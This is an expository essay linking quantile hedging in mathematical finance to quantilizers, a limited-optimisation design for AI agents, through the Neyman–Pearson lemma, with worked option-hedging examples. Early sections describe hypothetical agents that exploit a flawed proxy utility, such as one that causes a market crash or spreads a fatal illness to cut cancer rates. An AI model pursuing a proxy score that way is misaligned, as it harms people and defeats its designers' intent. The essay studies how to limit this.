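# Quantile hedging and quantilizers: does an optimality theorem from finance justify limited optimisation?

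## The two problems and the lemma they share

Quantile hedging is a method from mathematical finance for an investor who owes a future payment and has too little money to guarantee it. It finds the trading strategy that maximises the probability that the investor can pay. Föllmer and Leukert set out the general theory in *Quantile Hedging* (1999).

A quantilizer is a design for an artificial agent whose goal may contain mistakes. It picks at random from the highest-scoring part of a distribution of ordinary actions, rather than always taking the action with the highest score as an ordinary optimising agent does, so that an error in the score can do only limited harm. Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed it in 2015.

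Both solutions rank the possibilities, take them from the top, and stop when a budget runs out. They take this form because of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a theorem about statistical hypothesis tests. For the investor, the lemma can be used to prove that no other strategy does better. It is harder to say whether the lemma gives an equally good reason to build agents that optimise only up to a point, and the answer depends on the lemma's inputs in each problem.

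### The investor's problem

Suppose a bank has sold a contract that obliges it to pay, a year from now, an amount that depends on the price of a share. The amount owed is called the claim, written H, and it assigns a non-negative payment to every way the market might go. During the year the bank can buy and sell shares. If it trades so that its portfolio ends up worth exactly H whatever happens, it has a perfect hedge. Föllmer and Leukert begin with complete markets, in which every claim has a perfect hedge. The price of a claim in such a market is the cost of its perfect hedge.

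The problem uses two sets of weights on market outcomes. The objective measure P gives each outcome's probability, and the pricing measure P* (the equivalent martingale measure) gives its price. If a ticket pays 1 when a particular outcome occurs and nothing otherwise, its price today, ignoring interest, is the weight P* puts on that outcome. The ticket prices add up to 1, because someone who holds one ticket of every kind is sure to receive 1. So P* looks like a probability distribution, and the price of any payoff is its expected value under P*. P and P* agree about which outcomes are possible, but usually not about their weights. People will pay extra for money that arrives in a crash, so a ticket on a crash tends to cost more than the probability of a crash.

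A perfect hedge costs the expected value of H under P*, which is more than the investor has or wants to spend. Föllmer and Leukert give two reasons why someone might spend less even in a complete market. Capital is limited and has other uses, and a perfect hedge removes the chance of a profit along with the risk of a loss. An investor who spends less must leave some outcomes uncovered. The success set is the set of outcomes in which the final portfolio is worth at least H. In the other outcomes, the shortfall is the amount by which the portfolio falls below H. The investor wants the success set to be as probable as possible under P.

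The problem of when to buy and sell reduces to choosing the set of outcomes on which the strategy will succeed. A strategy that succeeds on a set must end with a value of at least H there, and its value may not fall below zero anywhere else. It therefore costs at least as much as a contract that pays H on the set and nothing outside it. In a complete market the investor can replicate that contract exactly, so only the choice of the set remains.

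### The agent's problem

A standard idealised agent takes the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average score of the action's consequences. MIRI's *New paper*, which announced Taylor's work, illustrates the problem with the example of an agent that is told to make money on the stock market and disregards whether it causes a crash. The agent's score is a proxy utility, which covers only part of what its designers want. Their true utility also includes the rest, such as avoiding a crash, but nobody has managed to write it down. An agent that searches widely enough for the highest proxy utility may find an action that scores well because of what the proxy leaves out.

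Taylor's design adds a base distribution over actions, γ, which might weight each action by how likely a human would be to take it. A q-quantilizer ranks all actions by expected proxy utility, keeps the top actions that together make up a fraction q of the base distribution, and draws one of them at random in proportion to its probability under γ. If γ makes a hundred actions equally likely, a 0.1-quantilizer draws one of the ten highest-ranked, each with probability 1/10 instead of 1/100. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under γ, a limit called the density cap. When q is 1, the agent simply samples from γ, and as q shrinks it becomes more like an ordinary maximiser.

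MIRI gives the example of a system built to cure cancer. It could reduce cancer rates by spreading another fatal illness, since people who die of one disease do not die of another. The proxy might rate this plan highly, but humans almost never do such a thing, so γ gives it almost no probability, and the density cap limits how far the agent can raise that probability. Taylor's theorem is that quantilizing is the best an agent can do by its own score while keeping this kind of guarantee. LessWrong's reference page, *Quantilization*, describes the design as more a theoretical tool than something engineers could readily build.

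A selection function φ describes the choice in either problem by assigning each possibility a number between 0 and 1, the degree to which that possibility is included. For the investor, φ is the fraction of the claim that the portfolio covers in a given outcome. For the agent, φ is the fraction of an action's base probability that is kept, before rescaling. In the example with a hundred actions, φ equals 1 for the best ten and 0 for the other ninety.

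### The Neyman–Pearson lemma

Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved their lemma in 1933 for a statistician who must decide from data whether to reject a hypothesis in favour of a rival. Rejecting a true hypothesis is a false alarm. The statistician wants to reject as often as possible when the rival is true, while keeping the false-alarm rate to no more than some limit, say 5 per cent. In this problem φ is the probability of rejecting given the data, so statisticians call such a function a randomised test.

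Stripped of its statistical setting, the problem has two measures on the same set of outcomes. A records what selecting an outcome gains, B records what it uses up, and β is the budget:

maximise ∫φ dA subject to ∫φ dB ≤ β and 0 ≤ φ ≤ 1.

With finitely many outcomes, the integrals are sums. The lemma gives the solution in terms of the ratio r = dA/dB, the gain per unit of budget. There is a cut-off c such that the best selection function, φ*, equals 1 wherever r is above c and 0 wherever r is below c. Where r equals c, φ* is whatever fraction uses up the rest of the budget. Outcomes that use none of the budget are selected first, and if the budget covers every outcome, all of them are selected.

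This follows from an exchange argument. Suppose a selection function uses part of its budget on an outcome y while leaving an outcome x, with a higher ratio, partly unselected. Moving a small amount δ of budget from y to x keeps the total budget the same, lowers the gain at y by δ·r(y), and raises the gain at x by δ·r(x), which is larger. The original function was therefore not optimal. Moving budget from a higher ratio to a lower one reduces the total gain.

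The same idea, applied to all outcomes at once, gives a complete proof. Compare φ* with any other φ that respects the budget, and look at the product (φ* − φ)(r − c) at each outcome. Where r is above c, φ* is 1, so neither factor is negative. Where r is below c, φ* is 0, so neither factor is positive. The product is therefore never negative. Adding it up with the weights B gives

∫φ* dA − ∫φ dA ≥ c (∫φ* dB − ∫φ dB) ≥ 0.

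The last step holds because φ* spends the whole of β and φ spends no more than that. (Any outcomes that cost nothing only add to the lead of φ*, which takes them in full.)

The proof does not depend on what A and B stand for. In the investor's problem, A is P, B is the cost of covering the claim, and β is the money available. In the agent's problem, B is the base distribution, β is q, and the ratio used for ranking is the proxy utility.

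### A market with four outcomes

Take a market that can end in one of four states, and an investor who owes 1 in every one of them.

| State | Probability (P) | Price of cover (P*) | Ratio P/P* |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.4 | 0.2 | 2.00 |
| Two | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.50 |
| Three | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.67 |
| Four | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.33 |

Covering all four states costs 1. An investor with 0.4 goes down the list by ratio and pays 0.2 for state one and 0.2 for state two. Shifting 0.1 from state one to state three would lose 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 in covered probability and gain only about 0.07. The hedge has a 70 per cent chance of success for four-tenths of the full price, because the market prices the likely states cheaply. In the other 30 per cent of cases the investor has nothing to pay with. Föllmer and Leukert point out this weakness of their own criterion, which depends on whether there is a shortfall but not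 on how large it is.

With 0.5 to spend, the investor again covers states one and two and has 0.1 left, which is not enough for state three at 0.3. No other set of whole states within the budget succeeds with probability above 0.7. States one and three, for instance, cost exactly 0.5 and succeed with probability 0.6. If φ could take only the values 0 and 1, the extra 0.1 would therefore be useless. Under the lemma, the investor instead spends it on a third of state three, so φ is 1, 1, 1/3 and 0.

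A third of a state can be interpreted in two ways. Föllmer and Leukert define the success ratio of a strategy as 1 where the portfolio covers the claim and otherwise as the fraction of the claim that it covers. The investor who holds a third of what is due in state three has an expected success ratio of 0.7 + 0.2/3, or about 0.77, although the probability of paying in full is still 0.7. Schied (2003), in *On the Neyman-Pearson problem for law-invariant risk measures and robust utility functionals*, notes that an independent random draw can replace the fraction, so that a contract pays in full in state three with probability one third and otherwise pays nothing there. For an investor, this works only if somebody will sell, at fair odds, a contract that depends on the draw. An agent that chooses its actions at random doesn't have this difficulty, because for it the fraction is already a lower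 probability of choosing an action.

In the table, the most likely states are also the cheapest to cover, so ranking by probability alone would have given the same order. The two orders can differ when the claim varies across states. Suppose the investor owes 4 in state one and 1 in every other state. Covering state one now costs 0.8, and its ratio drops from 2 to 0.5, below those of states two and three. With a budget of 0.5, the best hedge covers states two and three and leaves state one, the most probable, uncovered.

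The lower limit on φ matters too. In the earlier example, with a claim of 1 in every state and a budget of 0.4, an investor who could sell a ticket on state four for 0.3 would have 0.7, enough to cover the first three states and succeed with probability 0.9. In state four the investor would then owe 2 and own nothing. The rule that a portfolio may never fall below zero excludes this. Without it, the investor could reach a high probability of success by taking on debts that fall due in the states already given up.

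An investor can instead fix the shortfall probability and look for the cheapest hedge that achieves it. Föllmer and Leukert solve this version with the same lemma, with the roles of cost and probability swapped. In the four-state market, an investor who accepts a 30 per cent chance of shortfall must spend at least 0.4.

### The word "quantile", and what each side trusts

The word "quantile" means different things in the two names. In quantile hedging it is a probability of success, such as the 0.7 above. Föllmer and Leukert present their method as a dynamic version of value at risk, the banking practice of holding enough capital to get through, say, 99 per cent of cases. In a quantilizer the quantile is a slice of a ranked list of actions. The two numbers also have different roles in the lemma, where the investor maximises the probability of success and the agent's q is the budget. Decision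 theory uses the word in another way. Rostek (2010), in *Quantile Maximization in Decision Theory*, studies people who judge each action by one quantile of its possible results, such as the median, and choose the action for which it is highest, without the random draw that a quantilizer makes.

The literatures on the two methods appear to have developed separately. Föllmer first suggested quantile hedging in 1995, after a talk on earlier work by Martin Kulldorff about reaching a target by a deadline, and the resulting paper cites only work in finance, probability and statistics. MIRI traces the quantilizer to satisficing, which means settling for an action that is good enough, and does not mention hedging. Yet the density cap appears in both literatures. Schied works with a risk measure called Average Value at Risk, the highest expected liability under any distribution that makes no outcome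 more than 1/λ times as likely as P does. That constraint is the density cap with λ in place of q, though here it expresses a cautious person's doubts about P rather than a limit on how anyone may act. No published work seems to connect quantile hedging with quantilizers, so a translation between them has to be derived from the primary sources and justified step by step.

The main difficulty for such a translation is that the hedger trusts both P and the prices. If P is wrong, the figure of 0.7 is also wrong, and the money may have gone to the wrong states. If the prices are wrong, the hedger may be unable to afford the cover. But given both, the hedger maximises a probability they believe in and care about.

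The designers of a quantilizer trust the base distribution γ, but only on average. They assume that an action drawn from γ does tolerable harm in expectation, so some actions can still be disastrous if they are rare enough. An action with a chance of one in a million under γ has a chance of at most one in ten thousand under a 0.01-quantilizer. Whether that is acceptable depends on how bad the action is, and MIRI concedes that the method depends strongly on how the designers specify γ. The designers do not trust the score in this way, although the agent maximises it.

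## Hedging a call option with too little money

Föllmer and Leukert solve the investor's problem for a complete market by replacing the search for a trading strategy with a search for a set of market outcomes. They find the best set with the Neyman–Pearson lemma. In their main example, the investor has sold a call option and wants to spend less than a perfect hedge costs. A call option gives its buyer the right to buy a share on a fixed date at a fixed price, called the strike.

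### From trading strategies to sets of outcomes

The investor starts with capital V0, and the portfolio is worth V_T at the final date T. The interest rate is zero, so a perfect hedge costs H0 = E*[H], where E* is the expected value under the pricing measure P*. The investor has less than this, so V0 < H0. The investor may trade at any time but may not add money later, and the portfolio's value may never fall below zero. Among strategies that meet these conditions, the investor wants the one with the highest probability of success, P[V_T ≥ H].

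As already noted, this problem reduces to a simpler one:

choose a set of outcomes A that maximises P[A] subject to E*[H·1_A] ≤ V0.

Here 1_A equals 1 for outcomes in A and 0 for all others. The contract H·1_A therefore pays the claim if the outcome falls in A and nothing otherwise, and its price is E*[H·1_A].

For the formal proof, take any permitted strategy and let A be its success set. The portfolio is worth at least H inside A and at least zero outside it, so V_T is at least H·1_A in every outcome. Trading at market prices cannot raise the expected value of a portfolio under P*, which gives

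V0 ≥ E*[V_T] ≥ E*[H·1_A].

The success set of every permitted strategy therefore satisfies the cost limit, so its probability cannot exceed that of the best such set, Ã. The investor can reach this bound by replicating the payoff H·1_Ã, which is possible in a complete market and affordable because its price is at most V0. The resulting portfolio covers the claim everywhere in Ã, and its success set cannot have a higher probability than Ã, so Ã is its success set.

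Föllmer and Leukert call the contract H·1_Ã a knockout option, the traders' term for an option that lapses under stated conditions. An investor who cannot afford to hedge the original claim hedges this cheaper one perfectly.

### Finding the best set

The cost limit is not yet in the form that the lemma requires, because the cost of covering an outcome depends on the amount owed as well as on the outcome's weight under P*. Föllmer and Leukert combine the two in a new measure Q*, defined by

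dQ*/dP* = H/H0.

Q* weights each outcome by the fraction of the full price H0 that pays for covering it. These fractions add up to 1, and the cost limit becomes Q*[A] ≤ V0/H0.

In the four-state market, suppose again that the investor owes 4 in state one and 1 in each of the others. The full price is 0.8 + 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 1.6, so Q* gives the four states weights of 0.5, 0.125, 0.1875 and 0.1875. An investor with 0.5 can hedge states whose Q* weights total at most 0.5/1.6 = 0.3125, which is exactly the combined weight of states two and three.

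In the lemma's terms, P now measures the gain and Q* measures what the investor uses up. The best set consists of the outcomes with the highest ratio dP/dQ*, which is proportional to dP/dP* divided by H. So

Ã = {dP/dP* > ã·H},

where the constant ã is such that covering Ã costs exactly V0. An outcome belongs to the set if its probability is high enough compared with both its price and the amount owed. Outcomes in which the investor owes nothing always belong to it.

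Statisticians can read the same calculation as a test of the hypothesis Q* against the alternative P. Covering an outcome corresponds to rejecting Q* when that outcome occurs. The false-alarm rate is the fraction of the full price spent. The test's power, which is its chance of rejecting Q* when P is true, is the probability of a successful hedge.

### Why wealth must stay above zero

The proof uses the floor on wealth twice. First, the floor keeps the portfolio from falling below zero outside A, so the inequality V_T ≥ H·1_A holds there. Second, it rules out doubling strategies, in which an investor with unlimited credit doubles the stake after every loss until they win. In continuous time, such a strategy makes a sure gain from no initial capital, so without the floor the portfolio's expected value under P* could exceed V0.

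Lindberg (2009), in *Optimal partial hedging in a discrete-time market as a knapsack problem*, shows that without the floor, an investor with any amount of capital can cover the claim in every outcome except one, provided the market is complete and has finitely many outcomes. The investor chooses the least likely outcome as the exception and puts all the debt there. In the earlier four-state example, the investor had capital of 0.4 but could have covered the first three states with no money, by selling 2.33 tickets on state four instead of one.

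The result is more absurd in a model with more price moves. Suppose a share moves up or down 100 times and each move is upward with probability 0.9. The least likely path, 100 downward moves, has probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰. With no lower limit on wealth, a penniless investor could then "hedge" any claim with probability 1 − 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Bouchard's *Portfolio management under risk contraints* (2013) includes such a limit in the definition of the problem to avoid degenerate results of this kind.

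Completeness guarantees that the knockout option is available and makes P* unique, so that each set of outcomes has a single cost. In an incomplete market there is a family of pricing measures, and the cost limit has to hold under all of them.

### Money left over at the cut-off

The theorem assumes that some cut-off ã uses up the budget exactly. Such a cut-off exists whenever no single value of the ratio has positive probability, as in most models where prices vary continuously. In a market with only a few possible outcomes, some money may be left over.

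Föllmer and Leukert deal with this case by maximising the expected success ratio instead of the probability of success. The solution is the lemma's selection function φ̃, whose value at the cut-off is

γ = (V0/H0 − Q*[above the cut-off]) / Q*[at the cut-off].

With a claim of 1 in all four states and a budget of 0.5, this gives γ = (0.5 − 0.4)/0.3 = 1/3, the same fraction of state three as in the earlier example. The investor replicates the claim H·φ̃. When the budget fits exactly, γ is not needed and the strategy is the same as before.

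Someone who cares only about full payment has a harder problem. Lindberg identifies it as a knapsack problem, where the task is to choose the most valuable set of indivisible objects that fits in a bag of limited size. Covering outcomes in order of their ratio of probability to cost can then go badly wrong. Suppose there are two possible outcomes. One has probability 0.1 and costs 0.05 to cover, and the other has probability 0.9 and costs 0.5. An investor with 0.5 who starts with the better ratio covers the first and cannot afford the second, so they succeed with probability 0.1 instead of the 0.9 they would get by covering only the second.

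The error cannot exceed the probability of the first outcome that the investor cannot afford. In a realistic model that probability is tiny. Lindberg calculates that in the market with 100 moves, no single path has a probability above about 0.00003. In the call option example below, the final share price varies continuously, so indivisibility makes no difference.

### The least capital for a given risk

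For a fixed shortfall probability ε, the investor minimises E*[H·1_A] subject to P[A] ≥ 1 − ε. Minimising the cost of the outcomes covered is the same as maximising the cost of the outcomes given up, so the investor chooses which outcomes to give up by maximising their total probability under Q* while keeping their total probability under P to at most ε. By the lemma, the investor should give up the outcomes that are most expensive to cover per unit of probability under P.

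Bénézet, Nefzaoui-Blanchard and Pulido (2026), in *Error analysis for the numerical approximation of the quantile hedging problem*, state the least capital as a formula. Let Z = dP*/dP, so that Z·H is the cost of covering an outcome per unit of its probability. For a required success probability p, let q be the level that Z·H stays at or below with probability p. The least capital is

E[Z·H·1{Z·H < q}] + q·(p − P[Z·H < q]).

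The first term is the cost of covering every outcome cheaper than q, and the second is the cost of covering the fraction needed at the cut-off. In *On dual problem of imperfect hedging with life insurance applications*, Melnikov credits Novikov (1999) with a separate treatment of hedging with a given probability, also based on the Neyman–Pearson lemma. Melnikov extends this treatment to life insurance policies whose payments depend on share prices.

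### A ten-year call option

The Black–Scholes model, the standard textbook model of a share price, makes the calculation explicit. The final price is

X_T = x0·exp(σW + (m − σ²/2)T),

where x0 is the starting price, m is the expected growth rate (the drift), σ is the volatility, and W is normally distributed under P with mean 0 and variance T. Under P* the share has no drift, because the interest rate is zero. The variable W* = W + (m/σ)T then has mean 0 and variance T. The ratio of the two measures depends only on the final share price:

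dP/dP* = constant × X_T^(m/σ²).

When the drift is positive, this ratio rises with the final price. High share prices are cheap to insure relative to their probability, and low ones are expensive. But a call option with strike K obliges the investor to pay X_T − K when the share ends above K, so the obligation also rises with the price. The investor should cover the outcomes in which

X_T^(m/σ²) > λ·(X_T − K)⁺,

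where λ is a constant set by the budget and the plus sign means that negative values count as zero.

Föllmer and Leukert take T = 10, σ = 1, m = 0.5, K = 0.5 and x0 = 1. The exponent m/σ² is then 0.5, so the ratio of probability to price grows like the square root of the share price, while the obligation grows linearly. The probability covered per unit of capital is 3.49·√X_T/(X_T − 0.5). This is about 7 at a final price of 1 and about 0.35 at 100, and it keeps falling as the price rises. The best set to cover is therefore every outcome in which the final price is below some cut-off c.

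The full price of the option comes from the usual Black–Scholes formula. With Φ for the distribution function of a standard normal variable,

H0 = x0·Φ(1.800) − K·Φ(−1.362) = 0.964 − 0.5 × 0.0866 ≈ 0.921.

Now suppose the investor accepts a shortfall probability of 1 per cent. The cut-off, measured on the scale of W*, is

b = √T·Φ⁻¹(0.99) + (m/σ)T = 3.162 × 2.326 + 5 ≈ 12.357.

Converted into a share price, it is

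c = x0·exp(σb − σ²T/2) = exp(7.357) ≈ 1,566.

The capital needed is the full price minus the value of the part of the claim that lies above c:

V0 = H0 − x0·Φ((σT − b)/√T) + K·Φ(−b/√T)
= 0.921 − Φ(−0.745) + 0.5·Φ(−3.907)
≈ 0.921 − 0.228 + 0.00002 ≈ 0.693.

This is 75 per cent of the full price. The same steps with ε at 5 and 10 per cent give the other rows of the table.

| Accepted shortfall probability | b | Cut-off share price c | Capital needed | Fraction of full price |
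|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12.36 | 1,566 | 0.693 | 0.752 |
| 5% | 10.20 | 182 | 0.447 | 0.485 |
| 10% | 9.05 | 58 | 0.304 | 0.330 |

Föllmer and Leukert give the fractions as 0.75, 0.49 and 0.33. These look low partly because the share ends below the strike with probability 0.41. The investor then owes nothing, so a strategy with no capital succeeds 41 per cent of the time. A shortfall probability of 10 per cent overall therefore means failing in about 17 per cent of the cases in which the investor owes something.

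Each further increase in the probability of success costs more than the last. When that probability is 90 per cent, an extra 0.01 of capital raises it by about 0.46 of a percentage point. At 99 per cent, the same amount raises it by only 0.09 of a point, and the gain falls towards zero as the investor approaches a perfect hedge.

### Which outcomes the hedger gives up

The hedge fails exactly when the share ends above about 1,566. These are the 1 per cent of outcomes in which the investor owes the most. If the share ends at 1,565, the portfolio covers the full 1,564.50 owed to the buyer, but if it ends at 1,567, the portfolio is worth nothing.

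Under P*, a final price above 1,566 has a weight of only about 1 in 21,000, but the obligations there are so large that they make up a quarter of the option's price. Under P, they make up an even larger share of the investor's expected obligation. The investor owes about 11,850 on average when the hedge fails, so the hedge that succeeds 99 per cent of the time leaves about 80 per cent of the expected obligation uncovered.

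These parameters are extreme. A volatility of 1 means 100 per cent a year, and after ten years the share price has a median of 1 and a mean of 148. But savings are also large under more ordinary parameters. Bénézet and colleagues test their numerical method on a one-year put option, which gives its buyer the right to sell a share at the strike. The starting price and the strike are both 100, the drift is 10 per cent and the volatility is 20 per cent. By their formula, the least capital needed is 84, 54 and 32 per cent of the full price for shortfall probabilities of 1, 5 and 10 per cent. The seller of a put owes most when the share falls furthest, and the hedger again leaves the largest obligations uncovered. At a shortfall probability of 1 per cent, this happens when the share ends below about 68.

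The sudden drop in the payoff at the cut-off also makes the hedge hard to carry out. For the call, the knockout option is equivalent to owning a call with strike K, owing a call with strike c, and owing a fixed payment of c − K if the share ends above c. Bouchard warns that replicating a payoff with such a jump may require a position in the share that grows without limit as the final date approaches. If the share is near the cut-off of 1,566 on the last day, a small rise wipes out the whole payoff, so the investor must bet heavily against the share to reproduce it. The theorem assumes that the investor can trade continuously, in any quantity, at no cost.

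### When the share's drift is high

With a higher drift, the hedger may cover the largest obligations. If m is greater than σ², the exponent m/σ² is greater than 1, and X_T^(m/σ²) eventually outgrows the obligation X_T − K. Very high share prices are then cheap enough to insure, relative to their probability, to be worth covering despite the large sums involved. Föllmer and Leukert show that the success set splits into two parts, one below a lower cut-off c1 and one above an upper cut-off c2, and that the hedge fails between them.

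Ordinary shares can fall into this case. *Research of purchase option in case of hedging with set probability* (Dyomin and Trunov, 2007) draws the same distinction for a market with an interest rate r. The test there is whether (μ − r)/σ² exceeds 1, where μ is the share's drift and σ is its volatility. A share with a volatility of 20 per cent meets this condition if its expected return is more than 4 percentage points a year above the interest rate.

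For such a share, with a drift of 8 per cent and no interest, the exponent m/σ² is 2. If a ten-year call has a strike of 100 and the share also starts at 100, the cost of covering an outcome per unit of probability is proportional to (X_T − 100)/X_T². This is highest at a final price of 200, twice the strike. An investor who accepts a shortfall probability of 5 per cent leaves uncovered only the outcomes between about 192 and 208, where the obligation is between about 92 and 108. The hedge covers the claim in full whenever the share ends above 208, which happens with probability 0.42.

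Giving up the band saves the investor only about 7.5 per cent of the cost here, compared with more than 50 per cent at the same shortfall probability in the earlier example. The saving is small because the cost per unit of probability varies little over a wide range of final prices, so there are no unusually expensive outcomes to abandon. This ratio is still eight-ninths of its maximum at a final price of 150, and three-quarters at 400.

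The share has no drift under P*, so its real-world drift does not affect the option's full price, but it does affect the best partial hedge. If the investor in this example lowered their estimate of the share's growth from 8 to 3 per cent a year, the best hedge would no longer cover the largest obligations. Drift is hard to estimate from past prices, so an investor may have little basis for choosing between the two hedges.

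### A criterion that ignores the size of the loss

Föllmer and Leukert admit, as a weakness of their criterion, that it ignores the size of a shortfall. This is why the hedger in the low-drift example concentrates the failures where the most is owed. Abandoning a larger obligation frees more capital and is no worse by this criterion. In *Efficient Hedging*, they place quantile hedging at the risk-seeking end of a range of criteria that weigh the size of the shortfall differently.

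Barski (2014), in *On the shortfall risk control*, objects that the method can bankrupt any investor who uses it, because in the low-drift case the share price has no upper limit and so neither does the loss beyond the cut-off. He still maximises the probability of success, but requires that the shortfall never exceed a chosen amount. The investor must then have at least enough capital to buy the part of the claim above that amount, and uses the rest to make the success set as probable as possible. Barski solves this version with an extended form of the Neyman–Pearson lemma in which the selection function has a minimum value in each outcome.

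The rule changes which outcomes the investor leaves uncovered. In the ten-year example, suppose the investor can absorb a loss of at most 100. To cover the part of the claim above 100, the investor buys a call with a strike of 100.5, which costs about 0.43, or 47 per cent of the full price. If the investor starts with 0.693, the amount that gave a 99 per cent chance of success without the rule, 0.263 remains to cover the first 100 of the claim in the most probable set of outcomes it can buy. Above a share price of 100.5, the cost of this extra cover no longer grows with the claim, so it becomes attractive to insure the outcomes with the highest share prices. The best hedge now pays in full when the share ends below about 31 or above about 337. Between those prices it falls short by at most 100, and the probability of a shortfall rises from 1 per cent to about 11 per cent.

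## An investor who must reach a target by a fixed date

Quantile hedging grew out of a simpler problem than the call option, one where the investor needs the same amount, b, in every outcome. Martin Kulldorff solved it in *Optimal Control of Favorable Games with a Time Limit* (1993) for a gambler who wants the highest possible chance of reaching b before time runs out. A game is favourable if each bet has a positive expected gain. David Heath, whose talk prompted Föllmer's suggestion, worked out a continuous-time version. Browne's *Reaching goals by a deadline* (1999) solved the problem for an investor who can divide wealth among several shares and a risk-free account.

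Unfavourable games have an easier solution. According to *Controlling a Process to a Goal in Finite Time*, the player should maximise both the volatility of their wealth and the ratio of its drift to its squared volatility, if a single choice can do both. Doubling the stake doubles the drift and quadruples the squared volatility, so it halves the ratio. In an unfavourable game the drift is negative, so halving the ratio raises it towards zero. The largest possible stake therefore maximises both quantities, a strategy called bold play. If the drift is positive, a larger stake raises the volatility but lowers the ratio, so the player needs another way to choose.

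### The best chance of success

Suppose the investor starts with x < b and has T years, and the interest rate is zero. The market price of risk, θ, is the share's drift divided by its volatility, so a share with a drift of 8 per cent and a volatility of 20 per cent has θ = 0.4. Covering a set of outcomes A costs b·P*[A], so the investor can afford any set with P*[A] ≤ x/b.

In the Black–Scholes model, the variable W* used for the call option has mean 0 under P* and θT under P, and variance T under both. The ratio of the two measures is

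dP/dP* = exp(θW* − θ²T/2),

which rises with W*. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best set consists of all outcomes in which W* exceeds some cut-off k. The budget fixes the cut-off, because P*[W* > k] must equal x/b, which gives k = −√T·Φ⁻¹(x/b). The probability of success is then

P[W* > k] = Φ((θT − k)/√T) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(x/b) + θ√T).

If θ is zero, the game is fair and the best chance of reaching the target is x/b. A positive θ raises that chance, which approaches 1 as the deadline is moved later.

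If θ is 0.4, an investor who has 80 and needs 100 in a year can succeed with probability Φ(0.842 + 0.4), or about 0.89. The best portfolio replicates a digital option, which pays a fixed sum if a condition holds and nothing otherwise. If the share starts at 100 and has a volatility of 20 per cent, this option pays 100 when the share ends above about 83. In the other 11 per cent of outcomes, the investor loses all 80. An investor who put the 80 into the share and held it would lose only 18 per cent if the share ended at 82, but would have only a 21 per cent chance of reaching the target.

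The payoff is all or nothing because the criterion depends only on whether wealth reaches 100. Wealth above 100 does not make success more probable, and neither does wealth of 60 in an outcome that ends in failure anyway. The investor does better to move that money into an outcome where it can bring the total to 100.

### Trading as the deadline approaches

Let z be the fraction of the target that the investor has reached at time t. To replicate the digital option, the investor must hold shares worth

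b·n(Φ⁻¹(z)) / (σ√(T − t)),

where n is the standard normal density and σ is the share's volatility. The share's drift does not appear in this formula, a fact that Krabichler and Wunsch (2023), in *Hedging goals*, point out for the case of a single share. As long as the drift is positive, the investor doesn't need to estimate it in order to trade correctly, though the chance of success still depends on it. For the call option, by contrast, a different estimate of the drift could change which outcomes the hedger covered.

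The next table shows the value of the shares as a multiple of the investor's wealth, assuming a volatility of 20 per cent and 250 trading days a year. A multiple above 1 means the investor has borrowed.

| Fraction of target reached | One year left | One month left | One trading day left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 8.6 |
| 0.80 | 1.7 | 6.1 | 28 |
| 0.50 | 4.0 | 14 | 63 |
| 0.20 | 7.0 | 24 | 111 |

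An investor who falls behind borrows more relative to their wealth, and more still as time runs out. With half the target and one day left, they hold shares worth 63 times their wealth, so a 1.6 per cent fall would leave them with nothing. An investor who reaches the target's value early sells all their shares and stops trading. In theory wealth never drops below zero, because the investor adjusts the position continuously and sells as the share falls. Krabichler and Wunsch warn that an investor who trades only at intervals can lose far more than the initial capital, and that the strategy requires an unlimited credit line.

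They also simulate the strategy over ten years for an investor who starts with 70 and needs 100, with a drift of 8 per cent, a volatility of 30 per cent and interest at 1 per cent. The investor succeeds 93 per cent of the time with continuous trading, 47 per cent with weekly trading, and 1 per cent with weekly trading and transaction costs of 0.5 per cent. Average final wealth falls only from 93 with continuous trading to 88 with weekly trading and costs. Many of the new failures must therefore be near misses, which this criterion treats the same as ruin.

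### A narrow goal, fully optimised

Krabichler and Wunsch give an example of how little the criterion limits risk. An investor with a target return can choose between a bank account, which is certain to fall slightly short of the target, and shares in a start-up company. If the company does well, the shares end up worth 2.7 times what the money invested in them would be worth at the target return, and if it does badly, 0.37 times. If the bank's return is one percentage point too low, the investor needs to put only about 0.6 per cent of their wealth into the start-up to reach the target when the company does well. But the criterion ranks every larger stake, up to the investor's entire wealth, as equal to this one, because they all reach the target in the same outcomes.

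Maximising the probability of reaching a goal is thus full optimisation of a narrow criterion. The only limits are the budget and the rule against negative wealth. Within them, the investor chooses the strategy most likely to reach the goal and will give up anything else to raise that probability.

The criterion is reasonable when every shortfall has the same consequence. A borrower who will lose a house for missing the final payment may not care whether they are short by 1 or by 50, but a pension saver does. Krabichler and Wunsch put the probability of losing everything at about 25 per cent for an investor who starts with two thirds of the target and holds a share with a drift of 6 per cent and a volatility of 20 per cent. They consider this too risky for most practical purposes.

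### Investors under a value-at-risk limit

*Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management* (Basak and Shapiro, 2001) studies a similar problem, in which a risk-averse investor maximises expected utility but must keep the probability of ending below some floor to at most α. The investor's best plan divides the outcomes into three groups by the cost of insurance per unit of probability. Where insurance is cheap, the investor ends above the floor. Where it costs more, they end exactly at the floor. They don't insure the outcomes that are most expensive to insure, which have a total probability of α.

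The investor pays for the insurance partly by accepting less money in the uninsured outcomes. So when a large loss occurs, it is larger than it would have been without the limit.

Basak and Shapiro illustrate this with a one-year horizon, initial wealth of 1, a floor of 0.9, an α of 1 per cent, interest at 5 per cent, a market price of risk of 0.4 and logarithmic utility. With these numbers, an investor without the limit has a 28 per cent chance of ending below 0.9. The limit cuts this to 1 per cent, but average wealth in the worst 1 per cent of outcomes falls from about 0.40 to 0.35. The average shortfall below 0.9 across all outcomes drops by about nine tenths. In this example, the limit therefore does a lot of good, and does harm only in the extreme outcomes that regulators worry about most.

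The investor trades like someone chasing a target. If they are in danger of ending in the uninsured group partway through the year, they hold more shares than they would without the limit, hoping to get back to the floor.

The result assumes a complete market, continuous trading and a limit that applies only to wealth at the final date. Basak and Shapiro also assume constant relative risk aversion, a constant interest rate and a constant market price of risk to prove that expected extreme losses are higher. Some of these assumptions matter a good deal. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2013) allow prices to jump and find that the investor moves towards insuring every outcome, which eases the problem. Armstrong and Brigo (2017), in *Optimizing S-shaped utility and implications for risk management*, cite earlier work in which value-at-risk limits perform better when the risk is recalculated as conditions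 change.

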